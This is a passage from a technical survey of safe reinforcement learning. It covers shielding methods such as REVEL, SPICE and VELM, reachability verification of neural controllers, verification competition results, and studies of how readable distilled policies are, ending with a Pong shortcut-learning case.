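REVEL performed similarly to or better than DDPG on seven tasks and slightly worse on two. It did better than CPO on four tasks and slightly worse on two. These comparisons suggest that guaranteeing safety need not reduce return much.

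The benefit of updating the shield is less clear. REVEL beat a version with a fixed shield on four of the ten tasks, by a wide margin on noisy road and mountain car. (One reviewer thought the fixed shield was far better on mountain car, possibly from misreading the plots, which show cost, where lower is better.) In cruise control, REVEL's car closed the gap faster than the car with the fixed shield and braked later, without crashing. With an obstacle on the route, REVEL's path was smooth, while the path under the fixed shield bent sharply where the shield intervened.

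On the other six tasks, the updates brought no clear gain. They took about 87% of the computing time on average, excluding pendulum and cruise control, where the safety conditions are simple. On the two-dimensional noisy road, training the network took 16 minutes and synthesising the five shields took seven hours. A fixed shield offers the same safety guarantee without the updates, so an engineer should probably try one first and update it only if it intervenes often. Another reviewer asked how often the network rather than the shield was in control, which would have helped with this decision, but the published tables do not include it.

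### What REVEL requires in advance

The main limitation, which Anderson and colleagues acknowledge, is the fixed worst-case model. They built one by hand for each task, using piecewise linear formulas to approximate the physics. Where the physics contains a sine, the model uses linear upper and lower bounds and allows any value between them. For angles between 0 and 1 radian, for example, sin(x) lies between 0.84x and x. Wider bounds are easier to guarantee, but they make more actions look dangerous.

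Two reviewers questioned whether anyone would have such a model for a real problem. As with the 2019 shield, the proof holds only if the model is correct. The shield also has to know the current state. *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI* (2026) notes more generally that a shield's guarantees depend on assumptions about perception as well as the environment.

The starting shield is a smaller obstacle, because it can perform badly as long as it is provably safe. For example, a car that stays still never breaks a speed limit. But for a walking robot or a drone in flight, even a poor safe controller may be hard to find. One of the two reviewers who questioned the model also asked whether piecewise linear shields would work in high dimensions, where covering the state space might need very many regions. The ten tasks are too small to test this.

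The experiments also prove less than the theory describes, because their shields guarantee safety only for a fixed number of steps.

A network usually has to enter unsafe states during training before it can learn from a penalty to avoid them. The results for DDPG, which had such a penalty, show this difficulty with one reviewer's suggestion that a large enough penalty would make projection onto provably safe policies unnecessary.

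### SPICE: learning the model

Anderson, Chaudhuri and Dillig (2022) removed the need for a hand-built model and a starting shield in *Guiding Safe Exploration with Weakest Preconditions*. Their method, SPICE, learns a model of the environment from the data it collects and uses the model to train the network and to block unsafe actions. In the first round SPICE has no model yet, so a random policy acts without protection.

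At each step, SPICE replaces the learned model with a linear approximation around the current state, then works backwards from the safety condition to its weakest precondition. The weakest precondition is the loosest condition on a program's input that guarantees a given condition on its output. For example, if a program returns x + 1, the weakest precondition for a positive output is x > −1. SPICE does not distil the network into a symbolic policy.

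The paper's example is a car with a speed limit of 1 and a current speed of 0.9. Each step adds 0.1 times the acceleration to the speed, with an error of up to 0.01. Looking two steps ahead and assuming the worst errors gives two conditions on the accelerations a0 and a1:

```
speed after step 1:  0.9 + 0.1*a0 + 0.01 ≤ 1            so  a0 ≤ 0.9
speed after step 2:  0.9 + 0.1*a0 + 0.1*a1 + 0.02 ≤ 1   so  a0 + a1 ≤ 0.8
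```

If the network proposes a0 = 1, SPICE looks for the closest a0 that leaves a safe choice of a1. The paper gives 0.8, which is correct if the car cannot brake. If the car can brake, the closest safe value is 0.9, followed by light braking of −0.1. SPICE's shield changes the network's action as little as possible, whereas REVEL's shield replaces it with an action of its own.

In exchange, SPICE gives up the worst-case guarantee. If each prediction falls outside its error margin with probability at most δ, the state after i steps is safe with probability at least (1 − δ)^i. With δ = 0.001, that is 99.5% after five steps. SPICE looked five steps ahead in the experiments, and the theorem does not extend beyond that horizon. The paper's formula for choosing δ is far too lenient. For a 90% chance of safety over four steps, it allows predictions to fall outside the margin 98% of the time, whereas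 the theorem requires a rate of about 2.6%.

SPICE's horizon can be too short or too long. With a horizon of one step, the system easily reaches states where no safe action is left. With a long horizon, the model's errors add up until no action satisfies the conditions, and SPICE then falls back on a simple controller that may be unsafe.

On REVEL's ten tasks, SPICE had 4,607 violations in total, compared with 13,727 for CPO and 8,181 for a shield based on a neural safety predictor. Anderson and colleagues report average reductions of 89% and 73%, respectively, but they calculate these by averaging the ratios from each task. The 73% figure is strongly affected by mountain car, where violations fell from 2,389 with the neural predictor to 6 with SPICE. SPICE did worse than the neural predictor on three tasks, possibly because it cannot detect danger more than five steps ahead.

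Violation counts for the same method also vary greatly between papers. On mountain car, CPO had 3.6 violations in the REVEL paper and 2,374 in the SPICE paper. On noisy road, it had 8,526 and 0, respectively. Counts from different papers are therefore a poor basis for comparing methods.

### VELM: a learned model and a distilled shield

*Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning by Reachability Analysis over Learned Models* (Wang and Zhu) combines a learned model with REVEL's idea of projecting onto safe policies. Its method, VELM, searches for a formula made of arithmetic, sines and cosines that predicts the next state, and adds an error margin equal to the formula's largest error on the data. A verifier can follow such a formula over a whole episode much more easily than it can follow a neural model.

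In each round, VELM distils the network into a controller with a separate linear rule for every time step. It minimises the squared difference between the two policies' actions, while requiring the verifier to prove the linear controller safe in the learned model. REVEL meets this requirement by staying inside a box of coefficients proven safe. VELM instead measures how far the reachable states extend into the unsafe region, and increases the penalty for this until the overlap disappears. The verifier provides no gradient, so VELM estimates one by shifting the coefficients slightly in random directions and rerunning the verifier.

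The network may then act as long as the next state is one that the linear controller can reach. The guarantee has the same form as SPICE's but covers the whole episode. With δ = 0.001 and 200 steps, the guaranteed probability of safety at the last step is only 82%. VELM was far safer than that in the experiments, with almost no violations apart from the unprotected first round and 99.7% fewer unsafe steps than SPICE.

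VELM's shield also intervened less often than SPICE's. On cart-pole, it acted in 12% of steps, compared with 81% for SPICE. VELM's return was close to that of an unconstrained method on every task except a model of a molecular network, where its shield acted in 49% of steps. This is consistent with the regret bound, but that task may also be harder to perform well on safely because it starts close to the unsafe region.

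Shield construction took about 28% of VELM's computing time. With an obstacle on the route, it took 437 seconds, compared with 21,661 for REVEL, although differences in hardware and settings may explain part of the gap. VELM's weak point is its error margin, which is based on the largest error seen so far. Larger errors are possible, and VELM learns a new model only after a real transition has fallen outside the old margin.

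### Other trade-offs up to 2026

Several newer methods accept limited risk during training. *ProSh* (2025) adjusts action probabilities to keep the expected cost of unsafe behaviour within a budget, but this cost can exceed the budget by up to γΔ/(1 − γ), where Δ is the error of a learned cost estimate. At γ = 0.99, an error of 0.01 allows an excess of 0.99, or about one additional unsafe step if each unsafe step has a cost of 1.

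*Data-Driven Synthesis of Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets for Linear MDPs* (2026) is closer to REVEL. It expands the shield during learning and certifies each expansion with separate data, but the certificates are probabilistic and the method still assumes an initial shield. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) updates its shield continuously from new data. It must sometimes try forbidden actions to learn which ones are safe. This improves the shield but makes training somewhat less safe.

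Other methods don't ensure safety during training and prove only the final policy safe. One example is the tree repair method of König and colleagues. It needs known dynamics and its proof covers a limited number of steps, but the tree requires no shield once it is in use. In a control experiment on mountain car, every training episode began from an ordinary starting state, and 46 of 60 runs still ended with a proof, compared with 53 when the verifier's counterexamples were used. Much of the success therefore comes from repeated training and verification alone.

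Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues (2026), in *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers*, repair a controller without retraining it. Each controller divides the state space into cells and assigns one action to each cell. When the verifier finds a possible safety violation, the method searches for a different action in that cell. If no action there works, it tries changing the actions at earlier steps, going back one step at a time, because a car may already be going too fast to brake in time when the danger appears. The method changes only the cells it needs to. It repaired controllers on three tasks, including cruise control. The search always ends, but it may not find a repair.

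REVEL avoids proofs about networks, but some later methods make such proofs part of training. In *Verified Safe Reinforcement Learning for Neural Network Dynamic Models*, Wu, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2024) train a network while gradually increasing the number of steps for which they can prove it safe, though the proofs cover only a finite horizon. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026) describes a training objective that includes the verifier's bounds. On a quadrotor task, a model trained this way took a fifth as long to verify as one trained on counterexamples.

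## Bounding the largest difference between a network and its symbolic stand-in

A shield must check the network's action at every step because the safety proof covers only the program. This check becomes unnecessary if one can prove a bound on the difference between the two policies' actions. The network then acts like the program plus a bounded disturbance, so a safety proof for the program that tolerates a disturbance of that size also covers the network.

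### The argument in one dimension

Take again the object that moves from x to x + a, with a = −0.5x as the symbolic stand-in. Suppose someone has proved that the network's action differs from −0.5x by at most 0.1 for every x between −1 and 1. Then

```
network's action  = -0.5x + e,   where |e| ≤ 0.1
next position     = x - 0.5x + e = 0.5x + e
|next position|   ≤ 0.5 × 1 + 0.1 = 0.6
```

An object between −1 and 1 is still in that interval after one step, so the limit on e, the network's deviation from the formula, applies again at the next step, and the object never leaves the interval. In the REVEL example, the same arithmetic was applied to an outside push of up to 0.1 instead of the network's deviation.

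An object that starts in the interval stays there if the network and its stand-in differ by at most 0.5 in every state, so the stand-in can be a fairly poor copy. Suppose, though, that the network outputs −0.5x except within 0.0001 of x = 0.7, where it outputs +2. The average difference over the interval is only about 0.0002, yet an object at 0.7 jumps to 2.7, outside the interval. Distillation usually aims for a low average difference, which cannot rule out such a jump.

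This argument works poorly for symbolic policies whose actions jump, such as decision trees. If a tree's action jumps from −1 to 1 at a cut-off, any continuous network must differ from it by at least 1 near the cut-off. Better imitation cannot reduce the largest difference below half the jump. Linear formulas and polynomials are continuous, so they avoid this problem.

### From sample points to every state

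Nobody can compare the two policies at infinitely many positions. A Lipschitz constant makes a finite number of comparisons sufficient. It is a number L that limits how steeply a function f can change:

```
|f(x) - f(x')| ≤ L × |x - x'|    for all x and x' in the region
```

Suppose the network has L = 1 and the stand-in −0.5x has L = 0.5. Divide the interval from −1 to 1 into 100 cells of width 0.02 and compare the two actions at the centre of each cell. Every position lies within 0.01 of a centre, and over that distance the difference can grow by at most (1 + 0.5) × 0.01 = 0.015. If the largest difference at any centre is 0.08, the difference is at most 0.095 everywhere, which is below the required 0.1.

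Huang, Fan and colleagues (2019) built the verification tool *ReachNN* on this reasoning. It calculates L from the network's weights, one layer at a time. A layer can stretch the distance between two inputs by at most the norm of its weight matrix times the steepest slope of its activation function, the non-linear function that each neuron applies. The steepest slope is 1 for ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. For the S-shaped functions tanh and sigmoid, it is 1 and 1/4 respectively.

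The product over all layers is a valid L but often much too large. Five layers that can each stretch the distance between two inputs by up to a factor of 2 give L = 32, even if the whole network never stretches any distance that much. ReachNN reduces the estimate by tracking which inputs each neuron can receive. For example, if a tanh neuron only receives inputs above 1, its slope stays below 0.42.

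### Bernstein polynomials

At every control step, ReachNN builds a new polynomial that imitates the network only on the states the system could be in at that moment. Huang and colleagues describe this as a form of knowledge distillation for verification, but it does not produce a single program that a person could read.

For a network f with one input, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, the Bernstein polynomial of degree d is

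```
B(x) = sum over k = 0, ..., d of  f(k/d) × C(d, k) × x^k × (1 - x)^(d-k)
```

where C(d, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from d. B(x) is a weighted average of the network's outputs at d + 1 evenly spaced points, with most of the weight on points near x. Constructing it requires only the network's outputs, so it works with any mixture of activation functions. The polynomial is also never steeper than the network, so the same L applies to both.

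For example, a network might be a single ReLU neuron, f(x) = max(0, x − 0.5). With d = 2, B uses the network's outputs at 0, 0.5 and 1, which are 0, 0 and 0.5, so B(x) = 0.5x². The largest gap between f and B is 0.125, at x = 0.5.

For a real network the largest gap is unknown, and ReachNN can bound it in two ways. A theorem about Bernstein polynomials gives a bound before any sampling. For a box of states with m inputs and degrees d1 to dm,

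```
gap ≤ L/2 × sqrt(1/d1 + ... + 1/dm) × longest side of the box
```

In the example, the bound is 0.5 × √(1/2), or about 0.35, which is nearly three times the true gap. Halving the bound requires quadrupling the degree.

Sampling gives a tighter bound. ReachNN divides the box into cells and compares network and polynomial at each centre:

```
gap ≤ largest gap at any centre + L × diagonal of a cell
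```

With 100 cells, the bound in the example is 0.1225 + 0.01 = 0.1325. It exceeds the true gap by at most L times the diagonal, so a finer grid can bring it as close to the true gap as needed.

### Following the system forward

ReachNN uses the polynomials to calculate where the system can go. A physical system moves continuously while the network updates its action only at fixed intervals, so the calculation alternates between the two:

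1. Enclose all states the system could be in now in a box.
2. Build the polynomial P for this box and bound its gap ε to the network.
3. Let the system's differential equation run for one control period, with the action P(x) + e for any e between −ε and ε. A tool called Flow* computes a set that contains every state on the way.
4. Take the states at the end of the period and return to step 1.

The proof succeeds if the final set lies inside a goal region. Unlike the one-dimensional argument, the proof covers only a fixed number of steps.

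Recording only the range of the network's outputs is simpler, but it loses the connection between state and action, the same weakness that made plain interval arithmetic fail in the REVEL example. On a small non-linear system, the sets computed this way grew out of control within 25 steps, while ReachNN proved that the system reaches its goal after 35 steps.

#### Why the sets can still blow up

The bound on the gap grows with the box, and a larger gap makes the next box larger. Suppose the polynomial is −0.5x with degree 4 and the states lie within a distance r of zero. The theorem's bound is then L × r / 2:

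```
L = 0.8:   next r = 0.5r + 0.4r = 0.9r    after 35 steps: 0.025 times the start
L = 1.2:   next r = 0.5r + 0.6r = 1.1r    after 35 steps: 28 times the start
```

The real system may settle at zero in both cases, but the calculation cannot show this in the second. Sampling only delays this growth, because each step still adds some error and each box still contains states the system cannot reach.

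#### Why additional inputs are expensive

To keep the sampling error below a chosen precision, ReachNN needs L × side × √m / precision cells along each side of the box. With L = 10, a side of 0.1 and a precision of 0.01, the numbers are:

| Inputs | Cells along each side | Cells in total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 142 | about 20,000 |
| 4 | 200 | 1.6 billion |
| 12 | 347 | about 3 × 10³⁰ |

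The polynomial also grows with the number of inputs. With degree 3 in every input, it has 16 coefficients for two inputs and almost 17 million for twelve. In their experiments, Huang and colleagues mostly used degree 3 for two inputs but only degree 1 for four.

### What ReachNN could prove in 2019

Huang and colleagues compared ReachNN with two specialised tools, Sherlock for ReLU networks and Verisig for sigmoid and tanh networks. They tested six systems with two to four state variables, using four networks per system with 20 or 100 neurons in each hidden layer. The times are for successful proofs.

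| Activation | ReachNN proved | ReachNN time | Specialised tool proved | Specialised tool time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 6 of 6 | 128–7,842 s | 6 of 6 | 3–139 s |
| Sigmoid | 4 of 6 | 253–1,467 s | 3 of 6 | 7–34 s |
| Tanh | 2 of 6 | 244–1,481 s | 3 of 6 | 7–35 s |
| Mixed | 4 of 6 | 108–10,032 s | not applicable | – |

ReachNN was more general than the other two tools, neither of which could handle the mixed networks. It returned "no" for three networks, but Verisig proved that two of them reach their goal, so a "no" from ReachNN is weak evidence that a controller fails.

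The polynomials matched the networks much more closely than the bounds suggest. On one starting box, the sampled gap for the ReLU network was about 10⁻¹², so the network was in effect a simple formula there. The bound used in the proof was 0.009. Almost all of it came from the allowance for larger gaps between sample points, so a better way to bound the gap would have helped more than a better polynomial.

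### Retraining the network to tighten the bound

Since both bounds grow in proportion to L, one can also change the network. Huang and colleagues tried this on an inverted pendulum on a cart. The original network had an estimated L of 874.5, and the computed sets became useless by the tenth of 25 steps. They trained a new network to imitate the original while penalising steepness:

```
loss = average difference from the original network
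       + λ × product of the norms of the weight matrices
```

The new network had an estimated L of 14.7 and allowed much tighter sets, with similar control of the pendulum. It also had a different architecture, so the penalty may not account for all of the improvement. Fan, Huang and colleagues developed the retraining method further in *Towards Verification-Aware Knowledge Distillation for Neural-Network Controlled Systems*.

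The successor tool, ReachNN*, by Fan, Huang and colleagues, includes this retraining as an option and runs the sampling on a graphics processor, which made verification 7 to 422 times faster. This speedup can offset only a few additional inputs, because going from four inputs to five in the example above multiplies the number of cells by about 350.

Retraining the network allowed proofs that faster verification alone did not. On a task that required reaching a goal while avoiding an obstacle, ReachNN* ran for 12,718 seconds on the original network without a result, but proved the retrained network safe in 103 seconds. Retraining took an average of 245 seconds across the benchmarks. Two tanh networks that ReachNN had failed to verify were also verified after retraining.

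These proofs cover the retrained network, not the original. In the obstacle task, Fan and colleagues allowed an imitation error of 0.4. One could try to extend the proof to the original by bounding the gap between the two networks, but that calculation would again involve the original's large Lipschitz constant. Using the retrained network as the controller makes more sense, provided it still performs well. Such retraining is also a form of distillation, but it produces a network that is easier to verify rather than a readable program.

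### Does verification still need a symbolic policy?

The case for verifying a program instead of a network rested largely on the weakness of the network verifiers available to Zhu, Anderson and their colleagues in 2019 and 2020. Two annual competitions, one for verifying networks on their own and one for verifying networks that control a physical system, show how much these tools have improved since then.

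#### Networks on their own

The questions in the VNN-COMP competition have the form "for every input in this region, does the output stay within these limits?" The field has grown quickly. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports eight teams and 16 benchmarks in the main track. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports eleven teams and 24 benchmarks.

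The 2026 main track had 3,373 questions about 467 networks, with an average time limit of just over two minutes per question. Most of the networks have between a few thousand and a few million weights, and the largest has 138 million. The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, answered 3,164 questions, or 94%. The runner-up, Vibecheck, answered 3,108, although its developers had built it in two months with an AI coding tool.

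Each question in LinearizeNN, one of the benchmarks, is whether a neural controller for a taxiing aircraft stays within a given margin of a linear formula throughout a region. The argument in one dimension depends on exactly this property. The network has about 203,000 weights, and tools have an average of 15 minutes per question. The controller reads camera images, so the benchmark places an image generator in front of it and describes each image by four numbers. A proof therefore covers only images that this generator can produce.

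α,β-CROWN also builds a kind of symbolic stand-in, but it works from the weights instead of a grid of samples. It encloses each neuron's output between two straight lines. For a ReLU neuron whose input z lies between −1 and 1, for example, the output is at least 0 and at most 0.5z + 0.5. Combining these lines layer by layer gives two linear formulas in the network's inputs, one always below the output and one always above it. If they are too far apart to settle the question, the tool splits the problem into cases and tries again. The stand-in has become an intermediate step inside the verifier, and nobody has to distil a policy beforehand.

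#### Networks in control of a physical system

The second competition, ARCH-COMP, has a category for neural controllers. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes four tools and 12 benchmarks. One benchmark has the same equations, starting states, goal and time limit as ReachNN's largest task, a cart with a rotating weight. ReachNN took 10,032 seconds to verify a network with mixed activations on that task. In 2026, three tools took between 0.1 and 5.9 seconds on a network of the same size. The hardware differs and the network weights may too, but neither is likely to explain a speedup of more than a thousand times.

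The table gives those three tools' times on a selection of tasks. "3 × 64" means three hidden layers of 64 neurons.

| Task | State variables | Hidden layers | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart with rotating weight | 4 | 3 × 20 | 2.4 s | 5.9 s | 0.1 s |
| Steering a small vehicle | 4 | 1 × 500 | 8.0 s | 10.5 s | 7.1 s |
| Turning a rigid body | 6 | 3 × 64 | 5.2 s | 3.2 s | 7.2 s |
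| Robot navigation, ordinary training | 4 | 2 × 64 | 412 s | 135 s | not proved |
| Robot navigation, robust training | 4 | 2 × 64 | 2.3 s | 22 s | 7.6 s |
| Quadrotor | 12 | 3 × 64 | 33 s | 3,466 s | not proved |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 2 × 256 | not proved | – | not proved |

The two navigation rows support the idea behind ReachNN*. Training the controller on sets of states instead of single points made it up to 180 times faster to verify, and JuliaReach could verify only the set-trained version.

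Tools can now handle the quadrotor, which has twelve state variables, though the result depends heavily on the tool. CROWN-Reach had to divide the starting states into 1,024 boxes and took almost an hour. JuliaReach succeeded only after shrinking the starting range of each uncertain variable to a hundredth of its width.

Runs with many control steps remain difficult to verify. In the cart-pole benchmark, the network acts every 0.02 seconds and the pole must be almost still between seconds 8 and 10, so a proof must cover 500 steps. CORA proved this in 227 seconds, but only after the range of each starting variable was cut to 40%, which leaves less than 3% of the original starting region. Sasaki and colleagues suggest that the high control frequency causes the difficulty. They attribute the difficulty of spacecraft docking to its non-linear safety condition, in which the speed limit depends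 on distance.

Progress has also been slower here than for networks on their own. The 2026 tasks were the same as in 2025, and the tools solved essentially the same ones, although JuliaReach became two to three times faster on several. No controller has more than a thousand neurons or five hidden layers. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026) still lists scalability as a challenge for neural network verification.

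Verifiers can therefore now check a neural controller directly if the network is small, the system's model is known and the run lasts a few dozen steps. In such cases, distilling a program just to obtain a safety proof is probably unnecessary. The neural racing driver that Verma and colleagues distilled, however, has 1,800 hidden neurons and 29 sensors, which makes it larger than any controller in ARCH-COMP. Modern verifiers might well prove limits on its outputs like those that Verma and colleagues proved for their programs, but proving that the car stays on the track would also require a model of the car.

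A symbolic policy has a clearer advantage when the proof must cover runs of any length, as the barrier certificates of Zhu and colleagues do, but methods that verify the network directly are catching up here too. In one VNN-COMP benchmark, cersyve, verifiers check whether neural safety certificates meet their conditions throughout a bounded state space, for control tasks with two to six state variables. In another, they check the stability of a neural controller for a simplified quadrotor. That benchmark replaces the quadrotor's equations of motion with a small network to make verification manageable, so a proof applies to the real quadrotor only as far as this network describes it correctly.

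Direct proofs also depend on how the model times the controller's updates. In ARCH-COMP's single-pendulum task, three tools proved within about four seconds that the controller meets its specification if it updates its action every 0.05 seconds. The fourth tool, immrax, models the controller as updating continuously, and with continuous updates it found a starting state from which the same network fails.

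## Measuring whether people can read the distilled policy

As verifiers get better at checking networks directly, the case for distillation depends more on people being able to read the result. Most of the work described so far assumes they can, or treats a tree's low node count as proof. Kohler and colleagues (2025) tried to measure readability across many kinds of policy without using human readers, because user studies are slow and expensive.

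### Fifteen kinds of student

As teachers, they took trained networks from a public collection. They distilled them into 15 policy classes:

| Form | Sizes | Classes |
|---|---|---|
| Linear rule | set by the task | 1 |
| Tree with one feature per test | 4, 8, 16, 64 or 128 nodes | 5 |
| Tree with combined features in its tests | 4, 8, 16, 64 or 128 nodes | 5 |
| Small neural network | 2 × 2 to 16 × 16 | 4 |

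The comparison includes small networks, which are not symbolic, to test whether a tree is easier to read than a network of modest size. The tasks were eight classic control problems, four robot control problems in the physics simulator MuJoCo, and four Atari games in which the student received a list of object positions instead of pixels.

The three imitation variants are one algorithm with different settings. It is behaviour cloning with a single round of data collection, DAgger with several rounds, and Q-DAgger when VIPER's weights are added. Q-DAgger cannot be used on the robots because their actions are continuous, and Kohler and colleagues did not run behaviour cloning on Atari. The evidence that DAgger outperforms behaviour cloning therefore comes from classic control and the robots, and on the robots DAgger was compared only with behaviour cloning.

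About 35,000 of the 40,000 students are for classic control tasks and only about 400 are for Atari games. On average, students fell short on the robot tasks and Atari games, but hardly at all on classic control. These averages cover all 15 classes, including trees with four nodes, so they do not mean that the best student for a task fell short. Small networks tended to score highest on classic control, and trees on Atari.

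### Two stand-ins for a human reader

A policy can be hard to follow because a single decision takes many steps, or because the whole policy is too long to take in. Zachary Lipton drew this distinction in 2018, and it matters most for trees, where one decision uses only one path from the root to a leaf. Kohler and colleagues use the time a processor needs to compute an action as a proxy for the effort of following one decision, and the policy's size in bytes as a proxy for the effort of reading all of it.

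Raw timings depend heavily on software. The same group had already run into this problem in *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues, 2024), which introduced a distillation method called INTERPRETER. Its trees took 236 microseconds per action in a standard machine learning library and about 8 as plain Python, going by the figures for individual tasks. (The text gives 79, apparently a misplaced decimal point.) This thirtyfold difference doesn't reflect readability, since both versions are the same tree.

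The 2025 study therefore writes every student out as plain Python that performs one operation after another. The linear student for mountain car, in the version with three discrete actions, comes down to this in simplified notation:

```
y0 =  0.969*position - 30.830*velocity + 0.575    # push left
y1 = -0.205*position + 22.592*velocity - 0.630    # no push
y2 = -0.763*position +  8.237*velocity + 0.054    # push right

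start with:                  choice = left,    best = y0
if y1 is greater than best:  choice = no push, best = y1
if y2 is greater than best:  choice = right
```

Near the valley floor, at position −0.5, a car rolling left at 0.02 gets the scores 0.71, −0.98 and 0.27, so the program pushes left. If the car rolls right at the same speed, the scores are −0.53, −0.08 and 0.60, and the program pushes right. The program mostly pushes in the direction the car is already moving.

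A reader can also subtract y2 from y0 and find that left scores higher than right whenever 1.73 × position − 39.07 × velocity + 0.52 is positive. This one condition explains most of the behaviour. Computing time and size don't reflect this shortcut because both measure the code as written.

### What the measures showed

Before the policies were converted to this common form, distilled policies of the same class took almost the same time to run, whatever their size. After the conversion, the measures distinguished large policies from small ones. Trees are more readable than networks when readability is measured by computing time, but when it is measured by size, a network can be more readable than a tree with a similar number of parameters.

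The class of policy that best balanced readability and return varied by task. It was a small network on lunar lander and a tree on Pong. The most complex students did not solve Pong, so using a simpler student there did not reduce return. No student solved Seaquest, a submarine game whose state has 180 numbers.

The number of state variables was the best predictor of how long a good student policy takes to compute an action, with 81% of the importance in a statistical model. Part of this relationship is unavoidable, since a linear rule or a network has to multiply every input by a weight.

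Kohler and colleagues also compared their measures with verification time. For each task they generated 500 random questions about whether any state in a given region leads to an action in a given range. For lunar lander, a useful question would be whether the craft ever thrusts downwards near the ground. They kept only the questions for which the verifier found no such state, because a safety proof needs that answer. Verification time grew exponentially as the students became slower or larger.

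This test included only the small neural students, because trees need different software and their times would not be comparable. It is evidence that small networks are easier to verify than larger ones, but it doesn't compare trees with networks. Random questions also rarely describe a real danger, and Kohler and colleagues say that designing questions to cover all risks is an open problem.

### What people can do with a model in front of them

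The study's check against human judgement is weak. Kohler and colleagues cite user studies in which people understood trees more easily than models built from equations, and their results for computing time match this finding. They also cite Lipton's argument that a compact network can be easier to understand than a very deep tree, and their results for size match that argument. When two expectations conflict, almost any result will fit one of them. The user studies were about classifiers, in fields such as protein research, and nobody showed the distilled policies to people.

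A more direct test exists, though again for classifiers. Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, gave 1,000 people a tree, a logistic regression (a weighted sum turned into a probability) and a tiny neural network. The participants first worked out the model's yes-or-no output for one input. They then had to say what the output would be if the input changed slightly, without redoing the calculation step by step. The results are for the 930 who passed an attention check and said they had tried:

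| | Tree | Logistic regression | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worked out the output | 77% | 64% | 60% |
| Predicted the effect of a change | 77% | 62% | 54% |
| Both correct | 64% | 46% | 36% |

Guessing would score 50% in each of the first two rows, so people could not reliably predict what the network would do after a small change. Almost a quarter also predicted the tree incorrectly.

Slack and colleagues then counted the operations each model performs, which is close to what computing time measures. People took longer as the count rose, whether they were working out the output or predicting the effect of a change. Trees were the only models for which accuracy clearly fell as the count rose. Computing time is therefore a reasonable proxy for how long a person needs, but a poorer one for whether they get it right. It also doesn't reflect how much harder some operations are for people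 than others, since a processor handles a multiplication about as easily as a comparison, while most people would want a calculator for 22.592 × 0.02.

Studies with actual policies are much smaller. In *Optimization Methods for Interpretable Differentiable Decision Trees in Reinforcement Learning* (2019), 15 people traced cart-pole policies for five states each. They were faster with a tree or a list of rules than with a simplified network, and rated both easier to use. After seeing the full network, participants consistently said they would have given up on it. The trees were trained directly rather than distilled, but tracing a tree doesn't require knowing how it was produced.

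In a user study of INTERPRETER, 19 machine learning practitioners rated Pong policies from four methods on scales from 0 to 10, and INTERPRETER scored highest for explainability, interpretability and trust. Participants were told that they did not have to read the policies carefully, and they did not have to predict any actions, so the ratings measure how readable the policies looked to them.

Qian, Guo and Zhao (2026), in *ReShap*, had 50 people trace a tree distilled from a network that plays the Atari game Ms. Pac-Man. Its inputs are 16 numbers that a neural network extracts from the screen, and none of them has a name. One path runs like this:

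```
F13 = 6.81,  above 0.81:        go right
F7  = 0.00,  at most 1.97:      go left
F11 = 11.71, at most 20.08:     go left, action 7
```

A participant can do this tracing task perfectly without knowing that the game contains ghosts. Qian and colleagues conclude that their policies preserve human comprehensibility, but the task tests whether people can compare numbers and follow arrows. They list giving the features a meaning as future work. *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling* (2025) describes the same task.

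*Natural Language Specification of Reinforcement Learning Policies through Differentiable Decision Trees* (2021), which compares tree and text explanations, uses a stricter score. Participants predict the agent's actions in two phases, and the score weights each answer by their confidence. Someone who is wrong with confidence 0.6 in the first phase and right with confidence 0.8 in the second gains 1.4 points. The score penalises confident mistakes, which are the dangerous ones when a person has to approve a policy.

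None of these studies asked anyone to find a fault in a policy. Some recent work involves no human readers. For example, *Scheduling That Speaks* (2026) uses a language model to explain its programs and leaves studies with people to future work. The best evidence that reading a policy helps safety comes from researchers who noticed something odd while reading their own policies.

### The opponent's paddle in Pong

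The best-known case is in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues, 2024). Its agents receive the objects on the screen and relations between them, such as distances and speeds. A small network learns to choose actions from these, and VIPER distils the network into a decision tree.

On Pong, the tree's moves depended mostly on the vertical distance between its own paddle and the opponent's, and very little on the ball. This works because the built-in opponent follows the ball with a short delay, and the correlation between their vertical positions is above 99%. The ball also flickers on the screen, so the opponent's paddle may be the more reliable signal.

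To test whether ordinary networks do the same, Delfosse and colleagues made the opponent invisible while it kept playing. Networks trained on the normal game from raw pixels fell to the level of random play, as did the researchers' own agents. Importance maps, which highlight the parts of the image that affect a network's choice, had not revealed this problem. They marked both paddles and the ball, which looks sensible, but they do not show how the network uses each object.

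Hiding the opponent is a rather crude test because it produces images unlike any in training. A second version of the game keeps everything visible but makes the opponent stand still after it returns the ball, which breaks the correlation and changes little else. TU Darmstadt's *Current RL agents consistently learn shortcuts* reports that networks with perfect scores in the normal game also do worse against this opponent and choose counterintuitive actions.

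Delfosse and colleagues repaired their agents by removing the opponent from the inputs. The repaired agents can play both the normal game and the version in which the opponent is invisible.

### Editing a program by hand

INTERPRETER's distilled policies can be repaired without retraining. Its trees can test the difference between two features, such as "player's height minus ball's height". A tree that tests only single features has to approximate this comparison with a series of cut-offs, and on Atari no such tree came close to its teacher's performance at the sizes tested (up to 64 nodes).

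INTERPRETER computes the difference between every pair of features, adds these differences to the data and fits an ordinary tree with CART. Seaquest's 172 features give 14,706 differences, and the computer ran out of memory, so INTERPRETER first drops features that never change. This leaves 54 features and 1,431 differences. With 64 nodes, its programs matched or beat their teachers on six of eight Atari games, but they failed on the two-legged walker and the one-legged hopper.

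The Pong program, slightly condensed, is short enough to print:

```
if Player.y - Ball.y <= -0.59:
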